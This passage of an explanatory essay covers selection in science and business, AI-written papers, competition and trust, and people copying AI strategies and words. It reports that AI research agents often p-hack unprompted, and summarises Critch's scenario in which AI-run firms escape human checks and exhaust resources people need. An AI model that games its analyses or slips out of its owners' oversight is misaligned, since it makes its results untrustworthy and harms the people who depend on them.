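Researchers may also see what committees reward and act accordingly. Smaldino and McElreath quote Vankov and colleagues, who argue that scientists respond to incentives "consciously or unconsciously", so it makes sense for them to get as many publications as possible out of limited resources. Smaldino and McElreath think that such responses and selection probably both play a part, but concede that the evidence can't show how much each contributes.

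The best evidence for selection comes from researchers' mistakes. Vankov and colleagues found that psychologists widely misunderstand statistical power and other statistical ideas. According to Smaldino and McElreath, the common misunderstandings all make positive results more likely, while those that would hurt a career are much rarer. Selection would explain this pattern by leaving behind researchers who sincerely believe in methods that happen to get published, whereas researchers who deliberately chose methods to advance their careers would not need to be confused about them.

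The two explanations also differ in how fast they work. People can respond to a new incentive within months, but selection among labs works only as old labs close and new ones open. Copying successful colleagues falls in between, and Smaldino and McElreath expect it to speed up the spread of methods that get published. The faster methods improve after a reform, the more likely it is that people had been knowingly responding to incentives rather than following inherited habits.

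Some fields have begun such reforms. A growing number of journals accept sound studies regardless of the result. Many also offer registered reports, where they review the research plan and promise to publish the study before anyone collects data. Allen and Mehler found far more negative results among registered reports than in the literature generally. Psychologists have also adopted statcheck, a program that checks papers for inconsistent statistics. These changes suggest better practice, but they don't yet show that false discoveries have become rarer across fields. The survey of power can't show this either, because it ends in 2011.

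The reforms show that people can still partly control the process. In the model, researchers' good intentions make no difference, because those whose honest methods yield fewer papers leave fewer successors. Hiring committees, editors and funders can deliberately influence the outcome, since their choices determine which methods spread. Many committees read candidates' work, which Smaldino and McElreath give as one reason why plenty of good science survives.

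### AI-written papers

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made papers much easier to write. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) used shifts in word frequencies up to September 2024 to estimate that LLMs had modified up to 22 per cent of computer science papers, and up to 9 per cent of mathematics papers and papers in the Nature group's journals.

Authors who use LLMs produce more papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. After their first apparently LLM-assisted paper, authors posted 36 to 60 per cent more than similar authors who had not adopted LLMs, depending on the archive. The difference was largest, at up to 89 per cent, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom probably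 write in a second language. These figures don't prove that LLMs caused the increase, since authors chose whether and when to adopt them. The data end in June 2024, before much more capable systems arrived.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that more complex prose went with a higher chance of getting through peer review among papers written without LLMs, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Complex prose was a rough sign of care when it took effort to write, and reviewers who still rely on it will now favour the wrong papers.

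The editors of Organization Science could also see the papers that were never published. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews. Submissions rose by 42 per cent after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and readability fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. Heavily AI-written manuscripts accounted for nearly all of both changes. The editors rejected almost all of these manuscripts, which took up much of their time at this journal and did little for the people who submitted them. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* adds that manuscripts with very low AI scores were the most likely to be published in any journal.

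That depends on human reviewers, and more than 30 per cent of the journal's reviews now show some AI involvement. AI-written reviews focus more on theory and less on the data, where a careful reader would have the best chance of catching a false positive. *The natural selection of bad science* does not consider reviewers who change their own methods. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) extends that paper's argument to evaluators who adapt along with authors, and examines when the evaluators' choices reinforce what authors do.

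Gartenberg and colleagues also looked at whether incentives played a role. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas launched a list of leading business journals, and some schools then shifted their publishing towards those journals. After ChatGPT appeared, AI writing increased more in submissions from these schools than in submissions from others. Three years is too short for new labs to have replaced old ones, so most of this increase must come from people responding to incentives or copying their colleagues.

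Some evidence does not point to decline. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 articles in health informatics and concluded that LLM assistance is not simply a marker of poorer work. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. The frequency of about a thousand words had shifted, but most trends in vocabulary, topics and structure continued much as before. Papers also used more scientific terms. These measures can't detect false findings, however, because a paper with a false result can have the same vocabulary and structure as one with a true result.

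AI might also make careful work faster, so that effort would slow labs down less in the 2016 model. But even if careful labs worked as fast as careless ones, the labs that put in the least effort would still publish 5.4 times as much, because negative results would still go unpublished.

Saving time could make papers less thorough even if researchers cared only about scientific value. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, assume that LLMs make no errors and that researchers divide their time optimally among projects. Under these assumptions, a researcher should stop improving a paper once another month on it would add less value than a month on other projects. Suppose that all projects are equally promising, and that b months of refinement realise a share 1 − e⁻ᵇ of a paper's potential, where e ≈ 2.718.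 If it takes four months to reach a publishable result, the best choice is to refine the paper for another 1.9 months, which realises 86 per cent of its potential. If LLMs cut the four months to one, the best choice is to refine it for 1.1 months, which realises 68 per cent.

Total scientific value per month more than doubles in this example, so thinner papers don't necessarily mean worse science. Duede and colleagues also find that papers become more thorough if LLMs speed up the refinement itself. Their mechanism needs no selection and could operate within months.

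AI systems can now also carry out research from start to finish. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) cites findings that such systems often p-hack without any human telling them to, trying one analysis after another until the desired result appears. Students once had to learn bad methods from a supervisor or colleague, but labs that use the same AI system may all get them at once.

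Researchers normally guard against p-hacking by preregistering their studies, committing to an analysis before they have the data. This doesn't work well for studies that use an LLM as an instrument, because researchers can run the model many times before registering. The proposed remedy is to register the analysis for a model that hasn't been released yet.

LLMs may also make negative results more useful. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that researchers used to leave failed experiments unpublished because finding someone else's took more effort than repeating it, and that LLMs can now search and combine such records easily. This gives readers a reason to want negative results, but researchers still need a reason to write them up. In the 2019 model, publishing negative results made little difference until they earned nearly as much credit as positive ones.

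## Firms: selection by profit and the copying of practices

Firms that make money can pass on their practices, much as labs that publish a lot can pass on their methods. Economists had a theory of this selection decades before Boyd and Richerson modelled culture. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) begins with a flaw in the textbook assumption that firms maximise their profits. Managers can't foresee exactly what a decision will bring. Each option has a range of possible results, and when the ranges overlap, managers have no rule for identifying which option will turn out to earn the most.

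Alchian therefore made the theory independent of what managers aim at. A firm that makes a profit survives and a firm that makes losses disappears, whether the cause was skill, habit or luck. A firm can survive without earning as much as possible if it does better than its actual competitors, just as somebody wins a race even if all the runners are loafing.

In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, even though none of the drivers knew. If the petrol stations move to another road, the drivers stranded there set off again, and the traffic shifts to that road although no driver has switched roads.

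As a more realistic example, suppose that wages rise and no employer adjusts their workforce in response. Firms that already used less labour per machine now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up using less labour. In the Price equation, the selection term accounts for the whole change.

Long survival is also weaker evidence of good management than it seems. Alchian borrows a thought experiment from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand if they left the game to their heirs. A company that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck, and we can't judge whether it did without knowing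 how many companies started at the same time.

### From "as if" maximisation to routines

Milton Friedman used selection to defend the assumption that Alchian had given up. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, quotes his 1953 argument. In his view, a firm's behaviour may come from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot", but the firm prospers when that behaviour happens to match what a well-informed maximiser would do, and otherwise tends to lose resources. Economists can therefore predict behaviour as if firms maximised their returns.

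This claim is much stronger than Alchian's, as the special issue's introduction points out. Competition can only favour the best of the practices that firms have tried, and there may be a better one that nobody has thought of. Trial and error doesn't guarantee that firms will find it. Alchian compares a firm that improves in small steps to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can climb to the top of its own rock, but it might have to go down first to reach the top of the mound.

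Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, objected that Friedman's argument lacked a mechanism of inheritance. If chance determines what a firm does each year, a firm that did the right thing last year is no more likely to do it this year, so its growth doesn't make the right behaviour more common. Habits make behaviour persist, but a habit that suits one market may be a mistake in the next. Profitable firms must also expand for their practices to spread, and some owners prefer to keep the business small.

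In Alchian's example of the travellers, the roads supply this continuity, since each driver stays on the same one. In *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) proposed that routines do the same for firms. A routine is an established way of doing a recurring task, such as setting prices or deciding on loans. Routines rest largely on tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to write it down, so they last within a firm and are hard for rivals to copy exactly. Firms search for new routines when the old ones give poor results, and the outcome of the search is partly random, like a mutation. In *A Veblenian Critique of Nelson and Winter's Evolutionary Theory*, Jo (2020) questions whether the theory is really an alternative to mainstream economics, but accepts that it describes firms more realistically.

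Economic selection depends less on people's intentions than most of the cultural forces do. Content bias can reverse when people's tastes change, but managers who drop a profitable practice because they dislike it lose ground to those who keep it. The result still depends on what customers want, because a practice they refuse to pay for isn't profitable even if many managers believe in it.

### The two models in one equation

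In economic selection, a practice succeeds when the firms that use it grow, whereas in cultural evolution it succeeds when people adopt it, even if it harms its users. Economic selection also ties a practice to its firm, so the practice spreads as the firm hires people and opens branches. A cultural variant can pass to a rival through a new employee, a consultant or a magazine article, without the original firm growing.

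Economic models also usually take people's wants as fixed and are used to work out which firms satisfy them at the lowest cost, whereas cultural evolution treats wants as learned and so can address value drift directly. To explain a change in values, economic selection also needs an account of how firms' behavior affects what people come to care about.

Economists and cultural theorists share some ground, because Alchian already treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity. Firms copy what successful firms have in common, which is how certain mark-ups, accounting ratios and advertising budgets become conventional. Since nobody knows for certain what caused the success, firms may copy practices that had nothing to do with it, as people do under prestige bias. Imitation also protects managers from blame, because people excuse a failure that followed the usual rules but see a manager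 who failed by departing from them as reckless.

Both models fit the replicator equation, in which a variant's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. Let p be the share of all workers whose firms use practice A. Let g be the yearly growth rate of those firms, h the growth rate of the others, and ḡ = pg + (1 − p)h the average. If no firm changes its practices, the share of A changes each year by approximately

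p(g − ḡ) = p(1 − p)(g − h)

Content bias adds Bp(1 − p) in each round, which has the same form, with a copying advantage B in place of the difference in growth. If A slows its users' growth by s, so that g − h = −s, the combined change is

(B − s)p(1 − p)

For example, let A be a long daily meeting that slows a firm's growth by 2 percentage points a year, so s = 0.02. Managers who see such meetings at other firms tend to be impressed. Each year, every firm without the meetings observes one other firm, chosen with a probability proportional to its size. If that firm holds them, the observer adopts them with a probability of 5 per cent, so B = 0.05. The share of workers who attend the meetings, p, changes by (0.05 − 0.02)p(1 − p) a year. When p is 0.2, slower growth lowers the share by 0.32 percentage points a year and copying raises it by 0.80, so it rises by 0.48 overall.

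The meetings therefore spread, and once every firm holds them, each grows 2 points more slowly than it would without them. If they slowed growth by 8 points instead, the net effect would be 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03, and the meetings would become less common. The table shows how long the change takes when the advantages stay constant.

| Growth penalty (s) | Copying advantage (B) | Net advantage | Direction | Years between 10 and 90 per cent |
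|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | −2% | declines | 220 |
| 2% | 5% | +3% | spreads | 146 |
| 8% | 5% | −3% | declines | 146 |
| 2% | 50% | +48% | spreads | 9 |

Economic selection is the better guide when a practice has a large, quick effect on growth, rivals can take a weak firm's customers, and the practice is hard to copy. Otherwise copying is the better guide, as when a monopoly or subsidy protects firms from their mistakes, or when a practice is easy to see and imitate. A difference in growth of 2 points a year could take two centuries to eliminate a practice that nobody copied, and a fashion could come and go several times in that period.

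If firms copy whichever rivals earn the most, and can tell which practice made the difference, B has the same sign as the profit advantage. Both models then predict the same direction of change and differ only in its speed. Their predicted directions differ when firms copy on some other basis, such as fame, fashion or ease of use. Conformity can also protect an unprofitable practice that is already common. Adding a conformist bias of D = 0.1 to the third row of the table makes the net advantage −0.03 + 0.1(2p − 1), so the meetings would last if more than 65 per cent of workers already attended them.

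Guided variation doesn't fit the equation, because firms that work out the value of a practice for themselves don't need other firms to have adopted it first.

### Competition between firms and trust

Competition for profit may also change what people believe and value. *The origins of human prosociality* (2018), by the economists Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele, reports that competition between firms raises trust. They measured trust with a standard survey question that asks whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful. They present the results as support for cultural group selection, with firms as the groups.

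The first kind of evidence compares industries. *Competition Builds Trust*, an earlier working paper by Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2011), matched about 600 American workers to 107 industries. It measured competition by the share of an industry's sales that did not go to its 50 largest firms. This share ranged from 1.2 per cent for companies that make chocolate from cacao beans to 87 per cent for used-car dealers. Where it was 10 percentage points higher, workers were 1.9 percentage points more likely to usually trust people, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. Across that range, the estimate implies a difference of about 16 points.

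To check whether trusting people simply choose competitive industries, the researchers compared workers with different amounts of potential work experience. Workers with little experience were no more trusting in competitive industries than elsewhere, but the difference in trust grew with experience. This suggests that working in a competitive industry made people more trusting, although the result was significant only at the 10 per cent level and the survey did not follow the same people over time.

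Banking reforms gave the researchers evidence closer to an experiment. American states had restricted where banks could open branches, sometimes to one county or a single building. From the 1970s the states lifted these limits in different years, credit became easier to get, and more firms started up. Francois and colleagues used 19,741 survey answers from 43 states. Before a reform, neither trust nor the number of new firms showed a trend that could explain what followed. Afterwards, the number of new firms per 100,000 people rose by about 8 a year, compared with an average of 234, and the share of people who trusted others rose by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points a year. In ProSocial World's *does competition increase trust*, Henrich puts the gain in trust after about a decade at more than 12 points.

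That is a large response to a rise of roughly a third in new firms, and the reforms also raised incomes and reduced inequality, either of which might make people more trusting. Allowing for both barely changed the estimates, but the researchers could not rule out every other effect of easier credit.

German data from 2003 to 2013 covers the same people as they changed jobs among 50 industries. According to ProSocial World, someone who moved from an industry shared by three firms to one shared by four became about 4 points more likely to say that most people can be trusted. Trust tended to fall among people who moved to a less competitive industry, and stayed about the same among those who did not move or moved to a similarly competitive one.

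The researchers also ran a laboratory experiment in France. Each player received €10 per round and could put some of it into a pool shared with a partner, according to UBC's *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers*. The experimenters increased the pool by half and divided it equally, so each euro a player put in returned 75 cents to that player. In the competitive version, a pair received its pool only if it had contributed at least as much as another pair picked at random. Players changed partners every round for 19 rounds. In the version without competition, first contributions averaged just over €2 and later ones declined, according to Darwinian Business' *cultural group selection in the workplace* (2018). In the competitive version, contributions started twice as high and did not decline. Players in that version also reported more trust in people generally.

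### Selection or individual adjustment

Contributions in the laboratory were already higher in the first round, before any pair had failed or anyone had seen a successful pair to copy, so selection among groups can't explain the result. The rules had changed the players' incentives. Suppose both partners give €4. Each keeps €6 and gets €6 back, for a total of €12. If one of them gives only €3 instead, that player ends up with €12.25 in the ordinary game. In the competitive game, if the rival pair has put in €8, that player's pair falls short and the player is left with only €7.

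Oliver Scott Curry, who studies the evolution of cooperation, raised this objection in an exchange that Darwinian Business reports. Nearly every theory of cooperation predicts that people will cooperate more when cooperation pays better. Tim Waring, who studies cultural evolution, replied that the study still supports group-level cultural selection, because human groups can change quickly when their behaviour is cultural. Curry's point seems right about the first round. But norms can still matter, because a selfish player does best by matching what everyone else is expected to give, whether that is €2 or €8. Like punishment, competition makes many levels of cooperation stable, and players have to learn from one another which level to expect. Some players raised their contributions over time after meeting generous partners or rivals.

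The mechanism in the 2011 paper is also closer to adjustment than its language suggests. Francois and colleagues imagine firms of N workers, each of whom is either trustworthy and works hard or is a free rider. If nobody works hard, the firm closes with probability γ and pays no wages. Effort costs a worker c, and a worker outside the firm can earn W. Firms have to pay W + c to make hard work worth doing, and free riding pays equally well when the share of trustworthy workers is

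1 − [c/((W + c)γ)]^(1/(N − 1))

In a model with firms of five workers, where effort costs a tenth of the wage, the share of workers who are trustworthy depends on how likely a firm of free riders is to close. When the chance is 10 per cent, no workers are trustworthy. At 20 per cent, 16 per cent are, and at 80 per cent, 41 per cent are. Francois and colleagues call the pressure from closures "group selection", but free riders from a closed firm stay in the population and can find work elsewhere. Workers prefer whichever type earns more, and closures reduce what free riders earn. Workers copy others only when both types earn the same.

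Selection may have played a larger part in the survey results. When a German worker changed industries and became more trusting, the likely cause was the behaviour of new colleagues, which the worker either learned to expect or began to imitate. Those colleagues may have been cooperative because uncooperative firms had gone bankrupt, or because managers had reformed such firms when competition increased. Francois believes that both selection and a quick response occur. Macdonald (2018), in *More competition leads to increased cooperation*, quotes him saying that uncooperative workplaces find it harder to survive intense competition, but also that an hour in the laboratory had an immediate effect on trust.

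To settle this with the Price equation, researchers would have to measure cooperation inside firms before competition increased, then record which firms closed. If the firms that closed had been less cooperative than the survivors, selection contributed to the rise. Any increase within the surviving firms would count toward the transmission term.

The depth of the change is also uncertain. An answer to the trust question may reflect a person's own values or an accurate judgement that colleagues are behaving better, and experiments comparing answers with behaviour have produced conflicting results. *The origins of human prosociality* acknowledges that permanent effects in the laboratory "seem implausible". Competition between individuals can also have the opposite effect. Francois and colleagues cite the economist Samuel Bowles's review of earlier experiments, in which people generally showed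 less regard for others as conditions approached a perfectly competitive market.

### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a much darker account of competition between firms in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He describes how humanity could die out because of AI without any one person, company or machine being the main cause.

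In the story, several companies begin selling software that can do most of a manager's work. Firms in nearly every industry adopt it, and those that don't begin to fall behind. Automated firms negotiate faster and increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years, software and robots replace almost all the workers in these firms. People get cheap goods and generous severance pay, so it is hard to argue in court that the firms do harm. The firms pursue goals that developers tuned early on for productivity and that nobody fully understands. By the time people are sure that these goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

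Critch then changes who does what, but the ending stays the same. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate instead of losing their business, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and stricter ones relax theirs or lose influence. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to run its course whichever people, firms or machines carry out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant, where different people may lead at different times and someone who wanders off will catch up with the rest.

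The first step, in which firms everywhere adopt the software, doesn't require competition for profit. Managers could adopt it because firms they admire have, or because they fear being blamed if their firm is the last without it. As the last row of the table shows, strong copying could take a practice from 10 to 90 per cent of the economy in nine years, even if the practice slightly slowed the growth of the firms using it.

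The claim that other firms fall behind holds only if automated firms have a real advantage in costs or growth. Even then, differences in growth alone would spread automation too slowly for software to replace most workers within a few years. If automated firms grew 20 percentage points a year faster than the rest, they would still need 22 years to raise their share from 10 to 90 per cent. For the change to happen that quickly, existing firms have to convert, because they copy others, have calculated the returns, or expect to fail if they don't. The threat of going out of business can therefore change more firms than bankruptcy does.

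The timing of adoption would help to show which of these reasons applies to AI in real firms. Firms that adopt it for measured returns are likely to begin with trials, expand the profitable uses and drop the others. Firms that are copying are likely to adopt it after prominent rivals do, before anyone has measured the returns, and to keep using it despite disappointing results. The two can be hard to tell apart, since a manager may reasonably treat a rival's adoption as evidence that AI is profitable. Researchers can't separate them with a survey that only records whether a firm uses AI.

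Other steps could happen either way. Automated trading is more useful to a firm when more of its partners use it, so once the practice was common, firms could find it hard to abandon, much as they would under conformity. Countries might relax their rules because they are losing industry, or because they want to imitate a booming neighbour.

In Critch's story, owners who see the danger can't turn back one at a time, because firms that put production first outgrow those that hold back. Copying alone couldn't produce the story's ending. If firms had automated only because others did, any one of them could go back to serving people without losing anything. Hanson hopes that the same kind of pressure would correct maladaptive norms, but in Critch's story, once firms no longer need people as workers or customers, it removes practices that keep people alive.

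Critics of the story doubt that the pressure would be strong enough. A firm whose software did what its owners wanted might produce as much as any other and still spend the proceeds on human purposes. If that spending slowed its growth by half a percentage point a year, such firms would take almost 900 years to fall from 90 to 10 per cent of the economy. Critch thinks the slowdown would be much greater while automation is spreading. A board that stops to check its software's decisions is slower than one that doesn't, so each board gives up its checks, even though it would prefer that every board kept them.

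The remedy depends on whether copying or profit is the stronger force. If firms automate mainly because they admire or fear each other, a few respected companies that kept people in charge could lead others to do the same. If the pressure comes from profit, those companies would shrink, and their example would help only if their rivals accepted the same limits. Critch therefore wants research on how competing companies and countries could agree on such limits, alongside work on making each AI system do what its owners want.

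## Strategies and words that people learn from machines

In Critch's story, AI changes society because the firms that use it outgrow the others. AI systems can also affect people more directly, when people copy them. Go players have adopted strategies that a program discovered, and people who talk to chatbots pick up some of the chatbots' words.

### Machine culture

In *Machine Culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues define machine culture as culture that machines generate or mediate. Their framework covers how AI systems affect variation, transmission and selection.

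A machine adds to variation when it produces something new, as when an early version of the image generator DALL·E drew an armchair in the shape of an avocado. A chatbot takes part in transmission when it passes on what it has learned from human writing, often in altered form. Recommender systems, which choose the posts, books or possible friends that a website shows each user, take part in selection by affecting which variants people get to copy, though they create no new ones. People also select among machines, keeping some and abandoning others.

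Innovations changed culture before AI. Between 1300 and 1600, gunpowder from China gave Europeans new ways to fight, the printing press changed how ideas spread, and a revived interest in classical art changed which ideas people preferred. Brinkmann and colleagues expect AI to transform culture because it acts on variation, transmission and selection at once.

The framework doesn't predict the direction of change, and it often lists opposite effects as possible. Machines might amplify human biases or reduce them, and might help people explore new ideas or crowd those ideas out. Sober's complaint about earlier models applies here too, because sorting effects into kinds doesn't explain them. Measurements are more informative, and researchers have made careful ones for a game strategy and a set of English words.

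### A strategy that almost nobody found alone

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a machine's discovery can remain in use after the machine is gone. They had 1,155 people play a game for money. Each player made ten moves through a network of 12 nodes joined by arrows. Following an arrow could lose a player 50 points or earn them up to 400, and players saw only the arrows leading out of nodes they had already reached.

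Arrows worth 200 points were easy to find, so a player who always took the largest visible reward could earn up to 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. The arrows worth 400 lay beyond at least three losses of 50. A player who accepted those losses at the start could earn up to

3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

The researchers expected few people to find this strategy, because people tend to avoid losses and plan only a few steps ahead.

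The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the first eight players were machines, programs that had taught themselves the game by trial and error in about five minutes, while the people worked through six practice networks.

Players in later generations saw the average scores of five random players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player solve four networks, repeated each solution and then tried the same network alone. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. Everyone then solved four new networks for the next generation to watch, so memorising a route did not help.

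Of the 600 people in the all-human populations, one discovered the strategy and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90 per cent of the first learners chose to learn from a machine. Nine of the 15 mixed populations kept the strategy to the end, three generations after the last players who had watched a machine, and the other six lost it.

The benefit also shrank. People in the mixed populations outscored those in the all-human ones by 405 points in the first generation of learners and by 229 in the last. But many of them understood what they were doing, unlike the wheel-builders in Lille, whose test scores stayed flat. In each generation of learners in the mixed populations, about 30 to 50 per cent wrote that they accepted losses on purpose, though they knew their successors would never read this.

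The strategy lasted because people could choose whom to copy. Suppose half of those who study an expert master the strategy, and three of the first eight players are experts. If learners choose at random, the expected share of experts falls from 37.5 per cent to 19 per cent after one generation and to about 2 per cent after four. But a learner who sees five players' scores will find at least one expert to copy 98 per cent of the time, so about half of the next generation become experts. Once four of the eight are experts, any five players include one, and the share of experts tends to hold steady. The strategy can still disappear if several learners in the same generation fail to master it.

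Success bias worked as it should here, because the habit that people copied had produced the high scores. Success is much less closely linked to the copied habit when someone asks a good yam grower for advice about fishing.

### Three conditions for a lasting change

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery has a lasting effect on human culture only if people are unlikely to make it themselves, can learn and teach it, and can see that it works better than what they already do.

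They varied these conditions in a simulation with the same arrangement of generations. In it, machines were 1,000 times as likely as people to discover the best strategy. Machines gave a lasting benefit only when the strategy was hard for people to find, possible for machines to find, and not too hard to pass on. When learners chose whom to learn from at random instead of by score, the machines made no lasting difference.

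People can use a machine's discovery even when they can't learn it themselves. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can. Scientists use its predictions, but according to Brinkmann and colleagues, it had not given them new intuitions. People who depend on a tool in this way would lose the ability if they lost the tool.

The researchers had to adjust the game because, in pilot versions, people either found the best strategy without help or couldn't learn it at all. The researchers also removed the roughly 9 per cent of networks in which taking immediate rewards scored higher than accepting losses, and they showed learners accurate scores. The experiment shows that people can adopt a machine's strategy and keep it in use after the machine is gone, but it can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

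### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, in four games out of five. One of its moves was so unusual that the program put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo had first learned by imitating human games, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started without any human games, rediscovered human strategies and went beyond them.

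Researchers later used a similar program to grade the moves of professional players. The quality of the players' decisions barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly, according to *Machine Culture*. Go meets all three conditions, because players had missed these strategies over a very long history of play, they could learn them, and anybody can see who wins.

Go players copied AlphaGo's moves, but they also began making moves unlike both AlphaGo's and those of earlier players. They took new variants from the machine and changed them by their own reasoning, a process called guided variation. One dominant source can therefore increase variety, at least for a time and among experts who want to win.

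The evidence from Go has no comparison group, since players everywhere could study AlphaGo's games. The grading program also resembled the one players were learning from, so a higher grade partly measures similarity to the machine. This is a minor problem in Go, because playing more like a program that beats every human is a real improvement, but it would be a serious one for values, where people don't agree on what counts as an improvement.

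### ChatGPT's words in unscripted speech

People have less reason to copy a chatbot's vocabulary than its strategies, because a new word doesn't earn them points. Yet about a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the researcher Hiromu Yakura noticed "delve" coming up more often in their own speech. Yakura told Scientific American that this raised the question of whether other people's speech was changing too.

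Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024, substantially enlarged in July 2026) began *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* by identifying words that ChatGPT uses more than people do. They had several ChatGPT models edit texts that people had written before its release, then compared the edited texts with the originals. In abstracts of scientific preprints edited by GPT-3.5, the odds of finding "delve" were about 380 times as high as in the originals.

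They then looked for these words in unscripted conversation, where people have to come up with the words themselves and can't paste in a chatbot's sentences. They collected 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes from January 2017 to April 2026 and kept those in which at least two people took turns and a classifier labeled the talk unscripted. This left 824,634 episodes and 737,083 hours of conversation. They transcribed all of it with the same software rather than use YouTube's own transcripts, in which the word "um" jumped suspiciously around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its transcription program.

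In podcasts on science and technology, use of "delve" rose to about 44 per cent above its expected level between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It rose by 32 per cent in education podcasts and 31 per cent in business podcasts. In a sample covering all topics it rose by only 9 per cent, and in sports podcasts it fell by 7 per cent. The effect was therefore clearest among people who probably read and wrote a lot of AI-assisted text, and weak or absent elsewhere.

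Other words besides "delve" were also affected. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so, while two clearly became less common. On average, use of these words grew about 7 per cent a year faster than it otherwise would have. Words that ChatGPT avoids showed no matching decline. *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, a separate study of 22.1 million words from unscripted science and technology podcasts, also found a moderate rise in words associated with AI.

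### Separating ChatGPT's influence from ordinary language change

Word use changes even without machines, so the 44 per cent figure depends on a good estimate of how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT. The researchers used a method called synthetic control, comparing each word with a weighted average of other words whose use had followed the same path over the six years before ChatGPT's release. They chose comparison words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor avoids, and left out those closest in meaning to the word being studied, since people might have dropped "explore" because they were saying "delve".

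Suppose "delve" and its twin each appear in 10 of every 1,000 episodes before ChatGPT's release. Later the twin appears in 11 and "delve" in 16. The method treats the rise from 10 to 11 as ordinary change and attributes the further rise in "delve" from 11 to 16, about 45 per cent, to ChatGPT.

To see how easily such a gap could arise by chance, Yakura and colleagues repeated the calculation for 100 words that ChatGPT doesn't favour. None departed from its twin as sharply as "delve" did. They also tested 28 earlier dates as if ChatGPT had been released on each of them. On average, use of the 36 favoured words did not accelerate after these false dates, which counts against the idea that ChatGPT had just picked up words that were already catching on.

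Words that spread for other reasons followed different patterns. Words such as "pandemic" and "vaccine" surged in 2020 and 2021 and then declined, and technical terms such as "gpu" rose along with the AI industry. "Delve" and "meticulous" have no such connection to events or to new things that needed names.

The method assumes that ChatGPT did not affect the comparison words, but nobody can guarantee this because ChatGPT may affect all of language. Researchers also can't tell from podcasts whether speakers got the words from a chatbot, from AI-assisted text or from one another.

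One experiment tested whether people pick up words directly from a chatbot. In a picture-guessing game with 496 people, the researchers told the chatbot to use one word from each of several pairs, such as "mug" and "cup", and randomised the choice for each person. After 12 rounds and a three-minute distraction, people described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

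Yakura and colleagues say that the effect is about as large as in conversations between people. The setting may partly explain it, though, because the participants were describing pictures for a future player of the same game and had reason to keep to its vocabulary. They also had to remember a word for only three minutes.

The experiment helps explain why the words spread. Yakura and colleagues suggest that "delve" appealed to people because it sounds sophisticated, which would be content bias. But "mug" is no more sophisticated than "cup", so repetition alone must have some effect. If people simply repeat what they hear, a source that reaches hundreds of millions of people can make a word more common even if nobody prefers it.

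### Why "delve" declined again

Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. In the last six months of the data, it was 15 per cent below its expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below in the sample covering all topics. By then, newspapers and social media had made the word known as a sign of AI writing, and people may have avoided it to keep from sounding like a chatbot.

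OpenAI's newer models also used "delve" less, but this probably didn't start the decline. GPT-4o, which became free to use in May 2024, still raised the odds of the word in edited abstracts about 40-fold. GPT-5, released later, uses it less than people do.

Nobody seems to have intended the spread of "delve", and hardly anyone can have noticed it at first. The spread ended once the word became embarrassing and the bias in its favour turned into a bias against it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common than expected, perhaps because fewer people recognise them as typical of AI. This suggests that machine-made changes last longest when people don't notice them or don't mind.

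### Whether values travel as words do

Yakura told Communications of the ACM that a shift in language can reshape thinking, culture and public discourse. The podcast study doesn't test this. Someone who starts saying "meticulous" instead of "careful" may hold the same opinions as before. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) likewise separate evidence about who or what produces text from evidence about what words mean to people, and most of the evidence so far is of the first kind.

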